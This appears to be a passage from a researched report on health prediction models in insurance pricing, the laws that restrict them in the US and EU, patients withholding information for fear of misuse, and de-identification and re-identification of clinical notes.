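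| Life, disability and long-term care insurance | Generally allowed if health affects expected claims | Generally allowed if the data are relevant and reliable | Generally allowed, with national limits |
| Results of predictive genetic tests | Banned in health insurance; allowed for other cover in most states | Allowed only for Huntington's disease, in life policies above £500,000 | Many countries ban or restrict them |

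Under the Affordable Care Act, US insurers that sell to individuals and small employers may vary the price only by age, tobacco use, location and family size, and must accept everyone who applies during the enrolment period. Insurers may base a large employer's price on its workers' past claims, but they can't charge one worker more than a colleague because of illness. Short-term plans are exempt from these rules and can turn sick people away. Dutch law requires private insurers to accept everyone for the basic health package and to charge all adults on the same policy the same premium.

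The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops US health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide who is eligible. The Act counts family history as genetic information, so a health insurer could not use the line about the mother's breast cancer in the invented clinic note, but a life insurer could. Since 2020, Florida has also barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results unless a doctor has diagnosed the condition. Germany lets insurers ask for existing results only for large policies, such as life cover above €300,000. In Britain, limits on using genetic test results come from a code agreed between the government and the insurance industry, and insurers can still use family history.

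Under the GDPR, an insurer generally needs a person's explicit consent to use her health data to make a significant decision about her by software alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, and the same reasoning could apply to a company that sells health scores to insurers. The European Health Data Space will also forbid anyone who gets data through its research channel from using them to exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums. Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to limit insurers that cover consumer loans to considering a past cancer for at most 15 years after treatment ended.

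Predictions can also help insurers charge everyone the same price. In the example, a regulator could make every insurer charge $950 and then use the score to move money between them. An insurer would receive $2,430 for each flagged customer and pay in $347 for each unflagged one, so it would have little reason to avoid people who look ill. The Affordable Care Act's markets and Medicare's private plans use this method, called risk adjustment. Predicted cost is the right target for risk adjustment, although hospitals have wrongly used it as a measure of illness.

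Risk adjustment gives insurers a different reason to search medical notes. Medicare pays private plans more when their members have more recorded diagnoses, so plans search members' files, by hand or with software, for illnesses that doctors did not bill for. HHS's inspector general estimated in 2019 that diagnoses found only in these reviews had added $6.7 billion to payments for 2017. This is a secondary use of patients' notes for profit, though taxpayers bear most of the cost.

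Health insurers that cannot price by health can still use predictions to decide which claims to pay. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, reviewed 31 American lawsuits and reported harms. Several suits allege that insurers cut off elderly patients' care when software predicted they should have recovered, even where medical records showed they needed care for longer. None of the cases described concerns premiums, but the review included only cases that affected tasks doctors normally perform, so it provides little evidence about pricing.

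### What insurers look at now

Applicants for life, disability or long-term care insurance in the United States usually sign a form that lets the insurer collect their records. Companies such as Milliman sell prescription histories compiled from pharmacies and the firms that manage drug benefits. Many insurers also check MIB, an exchange in which member companies share coded notes from earlier applications. Electronic hospital records increasingly replace letters from applicants' doctors, so some applicants can skip the blood and urine tests.

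A prescription record shows which drug someone received, but the underwriter has to infer why. In 2018 the Boston radio station WBUR reported that a nurse had been refused life insurance because her records listed naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. She carried it in case she needed to save someone else. Mutual of Omaha refused long-term care insurance to a man who took Truvada to avoid catching HIV, and settled his lawsuit in 2019. In both cases the underwriters treated a precaution as a sign of danger, and the harm came from reusing ordinary records, with no model involved. Under US law, an insurer that acts on a purchased report must tell the applicant, who can then get a copy and dispute errors.

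Consumer data are less directly related to health. In 2019, after asking life insurers about their methods, New York's insurance regulator described models that were said to predict people's health from their shopping, location, type of phone or appearance in a photograph. ProPublica reported in 2018 that health insurers were buying personal data such as people's education, television habits and online purchases. The insurers said they used the data to find members who needed help, and ProPublica did not show that any of them had raised an individual's price.

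Insurers have also started using language models to read medical files. In the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a committee of US state insurance regulators, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best reports that most companies say they do not use AI for underwriting or that they monitor it if they do. Those that use it usually do so to turn documents into structured data. He gave extracting facts from medical records as an example of a task that needs meaningful human review, in which the reviewer has the information, time and authority to reject the result.

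The checks are important because models that summarise clinical text often turn a possible diagnosis into a definite one, as Du and colleagues found. Imsirovic said that insurers most often answer questions about oversight by saying a human is involved, but that he has seen little documentation. *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption*, the consultancy iason's summary of a European survey, adds that insurers rely heavily on outside providers for these models, so they may not know when a provider changes one.

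Nobody has published a count of how many premiums health prediction software has affected. According to Optro's *What the NAIC AI model bulletin actually asks insurers to prove* (2026), 92% of 93 health insurers surveyed use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it in some part of their business.

Insurance applications are also moving into chatbots. *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers* (Lehtmets, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the British insurer Aviva began offering initial life insurance quotes inside ChatGPT, with customers finishing the application on Aviva's own site. Nothing suggests that Aviva receives a user's other conversations, but someone who has spent months telling ChatGPT about her low mood might reasonably wonder whether it does.

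### How accurate the predictions are

The best published evidence from inside the industry comes from the American life insurer MassMutual, where Marc Maier and colleagues reported in 2019 that the company's "life score", a survival model trained on past applicants, outperformed traditional underwriting by 6% on the basis of claims. They also said the system saved millions of dollars in running costs. This suggests that a model can do somewhat better than experienced underwriters, at least on the company's own applicants. The results do not show how many healthy people the score overcharges, or whether its mistakes affect some groups more than others.

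Health insurers have better data, since they already hold their members' claims. Maisog and colleagues built a model to predict which people would cost more than $250,000 in a year, starting with 6,006 variables and keeping 255. About 37% of people who had already cost that much did so again, compared with 0.13% of everyone else. A company that wanted to avoid expensive customers could therefore use last year's bills alone to identify people who were much more likely to have high costs.

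Thirty-nine of the 255 variables described the member's neighbourhood, using census data on factors such as poverty, housing and the share of residents from racial minorities. If an insurer used the model to set prices where the law allowed it, some customers would pay more because of where they lived.

An applicant's face is a weaker source of health predictions. *Estimating Remaining Lifespan from the Face* (Fekrazad, 2023) describes a neural network trained on 24,167 photographs from Wikipedia and Wikidata of people who had since died of natural causes. Its estimates of how long each person lived after the photograph were off by 8.3 years on average. Fekrazad suggests that life insurers could use such models alongside medical examinations and mortality tables.

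Insurers have several reasons to be cautious about the study's model. Its errors were larger for younger faces, and people often buy life insurance when they are young. Almost everyone in the data was at least 50 at death, so the model had few examples of the early deaths that cost a life insurer most. It also seems to have relied heavily on visible age, which may add little for an insurer that already knows its applicants' dates of birth. A network designed to recognise the same person at different ages, and so to ignore ageing, performed worse than the one chosen for the study.

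Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues presented life2vec, a general forecaster, in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2023. They turned Danish registers of diagnoses, jobs and incomes into sequences of events, much like sentences, and used these to train a model of the kind built for language. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within about four years. In a test group where half the people had died, it was right about 78% of the time.

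The 50–50 mix makes that figure look more useful for predicting individual deaths than it would be in practice. Suppose that 1.5% of people in this age range die within four years, and that the model is right for 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 117 of the 150 who die and 2,167 of the 9,850 who survive, so about 95% of those flagged would live. An insurer could still use the result, since people in the flagged group would die at about 12 times the rate of the others. This calculation doesn't show how much of that advantage would remain after accounting for age, sex and smoking, which insurers already use.

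Lehmann told New Scientist that insurance companies should not use life2vec. He argued that insurance works because nobody knows who will be unlucky and everyone shares the burden. Nobody has reported an insurer using the model, and its Danish training data are held on secure government servers, so its use in insurance remains a hypothetical concern.

Delphi-2M, which Artem Shmatko and colleagues described in *Nature* in September 2025, forecasts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. They trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers and tested it, unchanged, on data from 1.9 million Danes. Its average AUROC was about 0.76 in the British data and 0.67 in the Danish data. For forecasts ten years ahead, the British figure fell to about 0.70. A standard blood test that life insurers can order predicted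 diabetes better than Delphi-2M did. The developers proposed medical uses, such as deciding whom to screen and planning health services.

Many life policies last 20 years or more, so these forecasts cover only part of the period an insurer has to price. But Delphi-2M's inputs are similar to the information an insurer can find in an applicant's file, and a company would not need the original model to train a similar one on its own records.

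Insurers have published very little about how well the scores they use perform. Outsiders would need to know how often a score flags people who later turn out to be healthy, and how often summaries of medical files contain errors that change a price. Insurers could answer the first question with their claims data, and the second by having doctors reread a random sample of files.

### Colorado's rule on outside data

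Colorado passed the most ambitious American law on insurers' algorithms in 2021. The current rule under it, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), covers life, car and health insurers that use "external consumer data". These data include credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchases, home ownership, education, court records and any risk score built from them. For health insurers, the definition expressly excludes medical records.

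Insurers that use these data must keep an inventory of their models, test them for unfair discrimination by race, and correct any discrimination they find. Their boards must oversee this work. Insurers remain responsible when a vendor supplies the data or the model. They must also give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. A health insurer that uses such a model to refuse or change treatment must leave the final decision to a clinician. Life insurers have had to report their compliance annually since December 2024, and car and health insurers since July 2026.

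Colorado also uses "unfair discrimination" in an unusual way, as ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) points out. In insurance law, the term has traditionally meant charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. Colorado's statute also covers using data in ways that disproportionately harm a protected group, beyond what a reasonable link to expected costs would explain. So an insurer could break the law even if its score predicts claims.

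The testing is difficult in practice because life insurers generally do not ask about race. A draft that the state circulated in 2023 would have required them to estimate race from applicants' names and addresses, then investigate if approval rates differed by five percentage points or more. Insurers would have had to infer a sensitive trait for every applicant to check whether their other inferences were fair.

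The rule would not have helped the nurse with the naloxone, because prescription histories are a traditional underwriting source and her complaint was that the insurer had misread her file, not that it was racially biased. Colorado's statute also protects disabled people, but the rule requires testing only for racial bias.

### The US commissioners' bulletin

Most other states have taken a milder approach. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It takes effect only where a state issues it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is here, but who will regulate it?*. It tells insurers to maintain a written programme for responsible AI use and encourages them to test for errors and bias. NAIC (2026) reports that 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by 1 May 2026, while California, Colorado, New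 York and Texas had rules or guidance of their own.

A written programme proves little unless somebody inspects the models. Since March 2026, 12 states have been testing a shared set of questions for examiners, which they planned to finalise at the association's autumn meeting. The set is not a certification, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The commissioners later widened the pilot, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Imsirovic suggested asking insurers for an example of an employee challenging a model's result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a good test because a company whose staff approve everything will struggle to find one.

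States may lose some of their freedom to regulate AI. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that favours a single national approach to AI and weakens the states' role. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reported that Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, replied that the states' cooperation on AI was consistent with federal law. Six months later, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled and the states were passing more AI rules. On 4 December 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) described a proposal that would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

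### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act lists AI systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Insurers will have to document these systems, control the quality of their data, assign a person to oversee them and assess their effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review.

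The remaining dispute is over which models the high-risk rules should cover. Actuaries have long set prices with generalised linear models (GLMs), which include the logistic regression in the clinic's depression program. In April 2026, EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, asked for an explicit exclusion for GLMs and the closely related generalised additive models (GAMs) when humans supervise them. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), EIOPA's reason was that these models are transparent and lack the autonomy that the high-risk rules were meant to address. EIOPA's *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) repeated the request in July.

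The Commission published draft guidance on the list in May 2026. Lehtmets notes that it is not binding, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In their reply, summarised by Hadjistyllis (2026) in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, the actuaries ask the Commission to consider how independently a system acts, whatever its statistical complexity or line of business. They also want an actuary's formal approval to count as human oversight.

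The case for excluding simple pricing models, such as linear ones, from the high-risk category is strong when their inputs are measures like age and blood pressure. Anyone can read the weights, and supervisors have checked such models for decades. Classifying them as high-risk would add paperwork but little information. The case is weaker when another AI system produces the inputs. For example, a language model might read an applicant's file and report "probable depression", and a linear model might then add 20% to her premium. The pricing step is easy to inspect, but the doubtful judgement comes from the language model. An exclusion could reasonably require that no other AI system produced the inputs.

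The actuaries also want the same test for every product, based on the risk that a model assesses. This could help or hurt insurers. A motor insurer that inferred epilepsy from a customer's purchases would be making a health prediction, although motor cover is not on the list.

### Should the price follow the risk?

Insurers argue that a person who expects to claim $500 has no obvious duty to pay $950 for an optional policy, and can decline to buy it. If enough people decline, the policy is no longer available to anyone. Risk-based prices also reward people for reducing risks they can control, such as smoking. Applicants sometimes know far more about their own risk than the insurer does. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that people who carried the genetic mutation for Huntington's disease were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

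Defenders of a shared price reply that most serious illness is bad luck, and that insurance exists to spread its cost. A $5,000 policy gives people who expect $5,000 in claims little beyond protection from surprises, and many could not afford it. People also want protection against higher premiums if their health worsens, which a policy repriced every year cannot provide. Long-term life policies largely solve this by fixing the price at the start. The incentive argument fails for risks people cannot change, such as a gene or a past cancer.

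How much a shared price costs depends on how strong adverse selection is, and economists have measured it in several markets.

Adverse selection can be severe in health insurance. David Cutler and Sarah Reber studied Harvard University, which cut its subsidies for more expensive health plans in the mid-1990s. Younger and healthier staff left the most generous plan, its price rose, and the university dropped it within three years. At another large employer, Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Mark Cullen (2010) also found adverse selection but estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost only about $10 per employee per year. Employers pay much of the premium in such schemes, which keeps healthy people enrolled.

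Requiring people to buy insurance has a similar effect. When Massachusetts required most residents to have health insurance, healthier people joined the market for individual policies and the average cost per customer fell. Martin Hackmann, Jonathan Kolstad and Amanda Kowalski (2015) estimated the welfare gain at about $335 per person per year. So insurers can charge a shared price without using health predictions if the law or a subsidy keeps healthy people in the pool.

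The evidence on life insurance is mixed. In 1999, John Cawley and Tomas Philipson found that insured Americans were, if anything, less likely to die than uninsured ones. In 2009, Daifeng He accounted for people who had died before they could appear in the data, and found that those who died within 12 years had been 19% more likely to buy cover. In long-term care insurance, Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry (2006) showed that people could predict their own need for a nursing home better than insurers could. But buyers were no more likely to need one on average, because cautious people, who tend to be healthier, also buy more insurance.

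These studies support letting insurers ask what applicants already know about their health, at least for large optional policies. Insurers can absorb some adverse selection on small ones. The British code on genetic tests follows roughly this logic, since it allows questions about only one highly predictive test, and only for policies large enough that a bad result might prompt someone to buy one.

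Arguments based on adverse selection give much less support to using predictions of conditions the applicant does not know about. A woman who does not know that her voice suggests depression cannot buy extra cover because of it, so the insurer has no adverse selection to prevent. The insurer may still want the score because it is cheaper than a medical examination or helps attract healthy customers from rivals. Sparing an applicant a blood test benefits her, but attracting healthy customers does not change the total cost to society.

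People may object to an insurer's use of software as well as to the price. For *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 Americans, each of whom judged one of four scenarios. In one scenario, a company used a program's prediction of heart disease to set medical premiums, which would be illegal for most US health plans. Participants preferred a human decision in three of the four scenarios, and many valued a person's ability to consider context missing from the data.

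A human reviewer could correct many of the score's mistakes, but some people would pay more as a result. Suppose the 45 low-risk people in the example could each show a doctor's report and have the flag removed. Their price would fall from $3,380 to about $598, and other unflagged customers would save a few dollars. The price for the 80 high-risk people still flagged would rise from $3,380 to $5,000, because the low-risk people would no longer be subsidising them.

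## How fear of misuse changes what patients disclose

A patient who thinks her medical file could raise her premium or bring the police can protect herself by saying less. The woman in the invented clinic note could have kept quiet about her friend's oxycodone, or missed the appointment. Her file would then lack a fact her doctor needs. If many patients did the same, a model trained on the clinic's files would learn from records in which the patients with the most to fear look healthier than they are, or don't appear at all. The model's scores for those patients would be less accurate, which would give them another reason not to trust it.

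A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something they are entitled to because they fear the consequences. Researchers study it through surveys of what people expect to do or remember doing, and through enrolment and appointment data, which record what people did but not why.

### Withholding information from doctors

Most patients keep something from their doctors, but usually not because they fear misuse of their data. Levy, Scherer and colleagues surveyed 4,510 American adults online for *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018) and found that most had withheld at least one of seven kinds of medically relevant information. Common reasons were not wanting the doctor to judge them or tell them how harmful their behaviour was.

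In a national survey in 2011 and 2012, 12.3% of 3,904 adults said they had withheld information from a health care provider because of concerns about the privacy or security of their medical information, according to *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* reports a share of 10.8% among 7,738 women surveyed between 2011 and 2018. These figures don't show what people withheld, and they predate the recent abortion bans and the transfer of Medicaid data to immigration officers.

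In the earlier survey, whether the provider used electronic records made no difference to whether patients withheld information. About 24% of people who rated their care as fair or poor had withheld something, compared with 8% of those who rated it excellent. Women who reported better communication with their doctors also withheld less. Patients may be responding more to the doctor than to the electronic records, although people who distrust institutions in general might rate both poorly.

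### Immigrants, Medicaid and hospital visits

In autumn 2025, KFF (2025) and The New York Times surveyed 1,805 immigrant adults in the United States, a sample that KFF describes as nationally representative. About half worried that health care providers would share patients' information with immigration officers, and 14% said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns. Among people who were probably undocumented, the shares were 78% and 48%.

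When asked only about the past year, 29% of immigrant adults said they had skipped or postponed care. Of these, 63% cited cost or lack of insurance and 19% cited immigration concerns. Those citing immigration concerns make up about 5% of all immigrant adults, a smaller share than the broader question found.

Enrolment data also suggest some avoidance. California had opened Medi-Cal, its Medicaid programme, to low-income adults regardless of immigration status. The number of adults covered by this expansion fell by about 70,000 in the second half of 2025, to 1.38 million. Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, estimated that 33,400 of these losses matched the general trend among other adults and that immigration arrests could explain at most another 13,700. Fear might explain the remaining 22,900, about a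 third of the total.

The fall in Medi-Cal enrolment may have had causes other than fear. California's governor had proposed in May to freeze coverage for undocumented adults, and rising wages may have made some people ineligible. Enrolment also fell slightly more among non-Latino adults than among Latinos, the opposite of what we would expect if Latinos had the most to fear from raids. Immigration arrests rose sharply in June 2025, the same month the federal government first gave Medicaid data to the Department of Homeland Security, so the figures can't separate fear of raids from fear of data sharing. Public Health Watch (2026) reports that more than 86,000 immigrants without legal status left Medi-Cal or were refused it in January and February 2026, but attributes these later losses to California's own cuts.

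Hospital visits seem to have changed less than health workers believe. In a survey cited in Georgetown Law's *Immigration Enforcement’s Far-Reaching Effects on Health Outcomes*, 84% of 691 health workers reported moderate or substantial falls in patient visits. *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients* (Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues, 2026) compared visits at five Massachusetts hospitals in the 24 weeks before and after 21 January 2025. The day before, the government had withdrawn a policy that limited immigration enforcement at places such as hospitals. Total visits hardly changed. Among patients who had no recorded insurance or a type of emergency cover open to undocumented people, visits fell by 11.2% for adults and 13.4% for children. The number of the most critical cases in this group did not fall (104 before and 122 after), so people may have stayed away mainly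 when they thought they could wait. Part of the fall may also be due to people leaving the area or to the two periods covering different seasons.

*Changes in Outpatient and Telehealth Visits Among Undocumented Patients* found no meaningful change in total visits to a public health system between the first halves of 2024 and 2025. Patients who were probably undocumented completed fewer in-person visits in some months, including 12% fewer in March, but used telehealth more.

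Some people still get care but avoid being recorded in a government database. In 2018 the US government announced plans to count the use of more public benefits against people applying for green cards. Afterwards, patients who were probably undocumented visited emergency departments as often as before, but they had to pay for about 1,755 visits that Emergency Medicaid might otherwise have covered, according to *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement*.

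Patient records can also become less complete. Montgomery, Madden-Rusnak and colleagues (2026) found that the share of missed appointments at a Texas clinic for high-risk pregnancies rose from 15% in early 2024 to 18% in early 2025. The increase was larger among Hispanic patients, but that comparison is less reliable because many more records in 2025 lacked the patient's ethnicity or language. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that some providers have reduced how much sensitive information they collect to protect patients' identities.

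### Pregnancy and drug testing

Pregnant women who use drugs have good reason to worry, since child welfare agencies send thousands of reports about them to the police every year. *Pregnant women and substance use* describes interviews with 30 women, 22 of whom had feared during pregnancy that someone would identify them as drug users. They were most afraid of positive tests, losing their children and criminal charges. But a 2026 review, *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy*, found that stigma was the most prominent reason for staying silent, ahead of fear and distrust, so repealing punitive laws would not be enough to make everyone speak openly. According to *Maternal Substance Use*, laws that punish drug use in pregnancy can also make doctors reluctant to find out about it.

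Laura Faherty, whose study linked punitive policies to more newborn drug withdrawal, suggested in a 2019 RAND statement that fear of punishment may keep women away from prenatal care and drug treatment. Later work partly supports this. *Research finds reduced prenatal, postpartum care* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2022) reports that women who used drugs in pregnancy were more likely to get late or inadequate care in states that treat such use as child abuse or require health workers to report it. *State Policies That Treat Prenatal Substance Use As Child Abuse Or Neglect* compared changes in outcomes between states with and without these policies, and found no reduction in newborn withdrawal and some evidence that women avoided drug treatment.

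The measured effect on prenatal care can be tiny, however. Evidence for Action's *Prenatal substance use policies and newborn health* reports that newborn withdrawal rose by 10% to 18% under punitive policies, while prenatal care fell by only 0.03% to 0.04%. If that figure covers all pregnant women, and the whole fall came from an assumed 2% who use drugs, those women's use of care fell by about 2%. That seems too little to explain the rise in withdrawal. Missed drug treatment could account for some of the rise, and hospitals may also have tested more babies once the results had legal consequences. In states that instead gave pregnant women access to treatment or other support, prenatal care increased and low-weight births fell by 2%.

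### Declining a genetic test

People who worry about an insurer's questions can refuse a genetic test so that they have nothing to report. In 2009 Louise Keogh and colleagues published a study of Australians who could learn whether they carried a bowel-cancer mutation found in their family. About half of those told that the result might affect their insurance declined, compared with about a fifth of those who were not told. The study was small and did not assign people to the two groups at random, but it recorded actual decisions about testing. Carriers who decline may not learn that they need regular colonoscopies, which prevent many cancers.

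Fear of losing insurance seems to matter less in decisions about testing for Huntington's disease, which has no cure. Before a test existed, most people at risk told researchers they would take it, but in most countries fewer than a quarter have done so. Quaid and Morris asked Americans in 1993 why they had declined the test, and they ranked the possible loss of health insurance behind the implications for their children and the lack of a cure. Uptake is also below a fifth in Britain, where the NHS treats people regardless of their genes.

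### AI scribes and chatbots

In 2025, Katharine Lawrence and colleagues at NYU Langone Health reported on 103 patients' views of AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note. After a basic explanation, 82% were willing to consent, but only 55% were willing once they had details of the AI's features, the data storage and the companies involved. A clinic that explains little will therefore get consent from some patients who would have refused if they had known more.

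This measured stated willingness, and patients who agree may still say less while the scribe is on. A clinic could test this by switching the scribe on for a random half of the patients who agree to take part, then comparing how many in each half mention drug use or low mood to the doctor. Consent may also reflect resignation more than trust. Some Reddit users whose posts Nayan and colleagues analysed seemed to regard growing data exposure as inevitable.

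People can be more open with chatbots. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgement. This fits Levy's survey, in which patients often kept quiet to avoid being judged. Zaman and Hoque add that chatbots' polite, validating language can make users feel they are in a private therapy session. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer, telling some that it was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed more sadness.

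*LLMs for health* (2026) surveyed participants on how likely they would be to share medical data with a chatbot, but surveys about future behaviour can't show what people type when they are worried at night. Users do sometimes consider privacy. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude for nearly all mental health questions, partly because of its privacy protections. But if someone tells a chatbot something she hides from her doctor, medical confidentiality does not cover the chat log as it would her medical record.

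### Which uses people accept

*Building public trust and confidence in secondary use of health data* (Bedenik, Cahir and Bennett, 2024) summarises earlier research showing widespread support for secondary use, mainly out of a wish to help others. People's worries include marketing agencies, employers and banks getting the data. They are more willing to share when they trust the organisation and have some control.

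How much control patients want over their information depends on how researchers ask. An Irish survey found general support for giving researchers anonymous records from family doctors without asking patients to consent to each study. A citizens' jury in Ireland, whose members considered the question for longer, wanted people to be able to decide regularly how others use their information. Even a patient who is happy to help researchers may withhold information if she cannot tell who else will see it.

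### How silence biases a model

Suppose a clinic cares for 10,000 pregnant women, of whom 2,000 fear that what they say will reach the police and the rest trust the clinic. In both groups, one woman in ten has used opioids without a prescription. Of the women who have used opioids this way, 30% become depressed after the birth, compared with 10% of the others. All the users who trust the clinic mention their opioid use, but only one in five of the fearful users does. The clinic trains a model on these records and phones every woman whose predicted risk of depression is above 20%.

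| | Women who trust the clinic | Women who fear misuse |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Used opioids | 800 | 200 |
| Opioid use on record | 800 | 40 |
| Opioid users who become depressed | 240 | 60 |
| Number of these the clinic phones | 240 | 12 |

The model estimates a risk of 30% for women with recorded opioid use and 10.3% for everyone else. Both figures are close to the truth, because the 160 hidden users are a small part of a large group. But each of those 160 women gets a score of 10.3% when her real risk is 30%, so she doesn't get a phone call.

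The errors grow if the fearful women also hide their depression. Suppose half of the fearful women who become depressed never tell a doctor, and the model learns separate risks for the two groups from a clue such as language or type of insurance. Of the 40 fearful women who admitted using opioids, 12 become depressed, but the records show only six. The model therefore gives these women a risk of 15% instead of 30%, and the clinic phones none of them, even though they disclosed their opioid use.

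Testing the model against the clinic's own records would not reveal the problem, because those records are missing the same cases. To find it, the clinic would have to interview every woman after the birth, as in the trial of the midwife's calls.

Insurers face the same problem when they ask about smoking. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants smoke and claim $1,500 each on average, while the others claim $500. If half the smokers deny it, the people recorded as non-smokers claim $611 each on average. If premiums match these averages, honest non-smokers pay $111 extra to cover the smokers who lied, and honest smokers pay $1,500.

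Avoiding care can instead make predicted risks too high. Fernández-Rhodes, Santana Aponte and Crookes (2026), in *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research*, point out that undocumented immigrants may seek care later, when their disease is more severe. A model trained mostly on such cases could overestimate the risk for other immigrants. The problem also affects research that most patients support, because each year since 2024 more than half the participants in genetic studies of coronary artery disease, stroke and heart failure have come from data linked to health records.

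The studies of immigrants and pregnant women measured missed visits and missing details but did not test models trained on the resulting records, so the size of the effect on real predictions is uncertain. The effect may also be hard to detect. In English emergency care data, about 15% of records lack a known ethnicity, and the share is higher for patients with fewer visits, according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*. A hospital that checks its model's accuracy for each ethnic group would leave out many of the patients it knows least about.

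## Technical safeguards

Patients would have less reason to withhold information if hospitals could use their notes without exposing them. Engineers can remove names from the text, limit what a model retains about any one patient, keep the notes inside the hospital, or store less data.

### Removing names from notes

De-identification means removing or replacing details that could reveal who a record is about. Under HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 categories of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most address details and all dates except the year. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. After either method, the Privacy Rule no longer covers the record, and the hospital may share or sell it.

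Safe Harbor would remove the patient's name and date of birth from the invented clinic note, along with the word "March". It would leave in the pregnancy, the low mood and the oxycodone, because researchers need them.

Older software finds identifiers in patient notes by their pattern, such as the shape of a phone number, or with a model trained to recognise names. Newer systems ask a large language model to rewrite the note with placeholders instead of identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best language model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of them. Stanford's TiDE, an older system, found 75.9%, although it ran without the list of each patient's real details that it normally uses.

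Even at 96%, about two identifiers per note remained. Almost a third of these were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. Naming such categories in the prompt recovered 48 of the 61. The language models also removed 414 identifiers that the human annotators had missed, and an expert who checked 49 of them confirmed every one. The human labels that hospitals use to test their software may therefore be incomplete.

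A hospital that sends its notes to an outside company for de-identification has already disclosed them. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, avoided this by running a language model on local hardware, together with pattern rules and a trained name-finder. The combination found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes, but the reported figures imply that nearly half of what it deleted was not an identifier. A version tuned to delete less found 96.5%, and 83% of its deletions were correct. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that faulty de-identification may change clinically relevant facts. For example, software that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname deletes a diagnosis.

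Some systems replace identifying details with realistic substitutes instead of placeholders. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) gives each patient a false name and moves all of that patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between visits. If the software misses a real name, a reader cannot easily tell it from the false ones. But combinations of age, date and place can still identify someone, and the developers do not claim that the output meets the Safe Harbor standard.

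### Finding people in de-identified notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how well removing identifiers from medical notes protects patients' privacy. They ran a widely used de-identification program on 222,949 notes from 170,283 NYU Langone patients, then trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and insurance type, whether their area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They then searched a list of everyone in the data for patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

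At best, this method identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as always guessing the most common answers. Much of the information came from the medical content itself. The model predicted the borough with an AUROC of 0.83 from the full notes, 0.78 from the de-identified notes and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone.

About 299 in 300 of these matches would be wrong, so they would be useless to a prosecutor and nearly useless to an insurer. Real outsiders would also rarely have a complete list of a hospital's patients, but they may know something about the person they are looking for. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State, which contained no names or addresses. The study used newspaper reports about 81 named patients to match 35 of them to a single record each.

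A hospital can estimate the risk of re-identification before it releases a document. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes software that simulates an outsider with background knowledge and lists the patients each document could be about. The list contains the real patient with a chosen degree of confidence. If it has only three names, the hospital can redact more or withhold the document. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk limit of 0.09, or about one in eleven. The average risk in the New York experiment was far below that, but the risk is highest for patients with rare diseases or unusual lives.

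De-identification makes it hard for an advertiser to link a diagnosis to a particular person or for an insurer to look up an applicant. It does not protect patients from a warrant served on the hospital, which keeps the original records.

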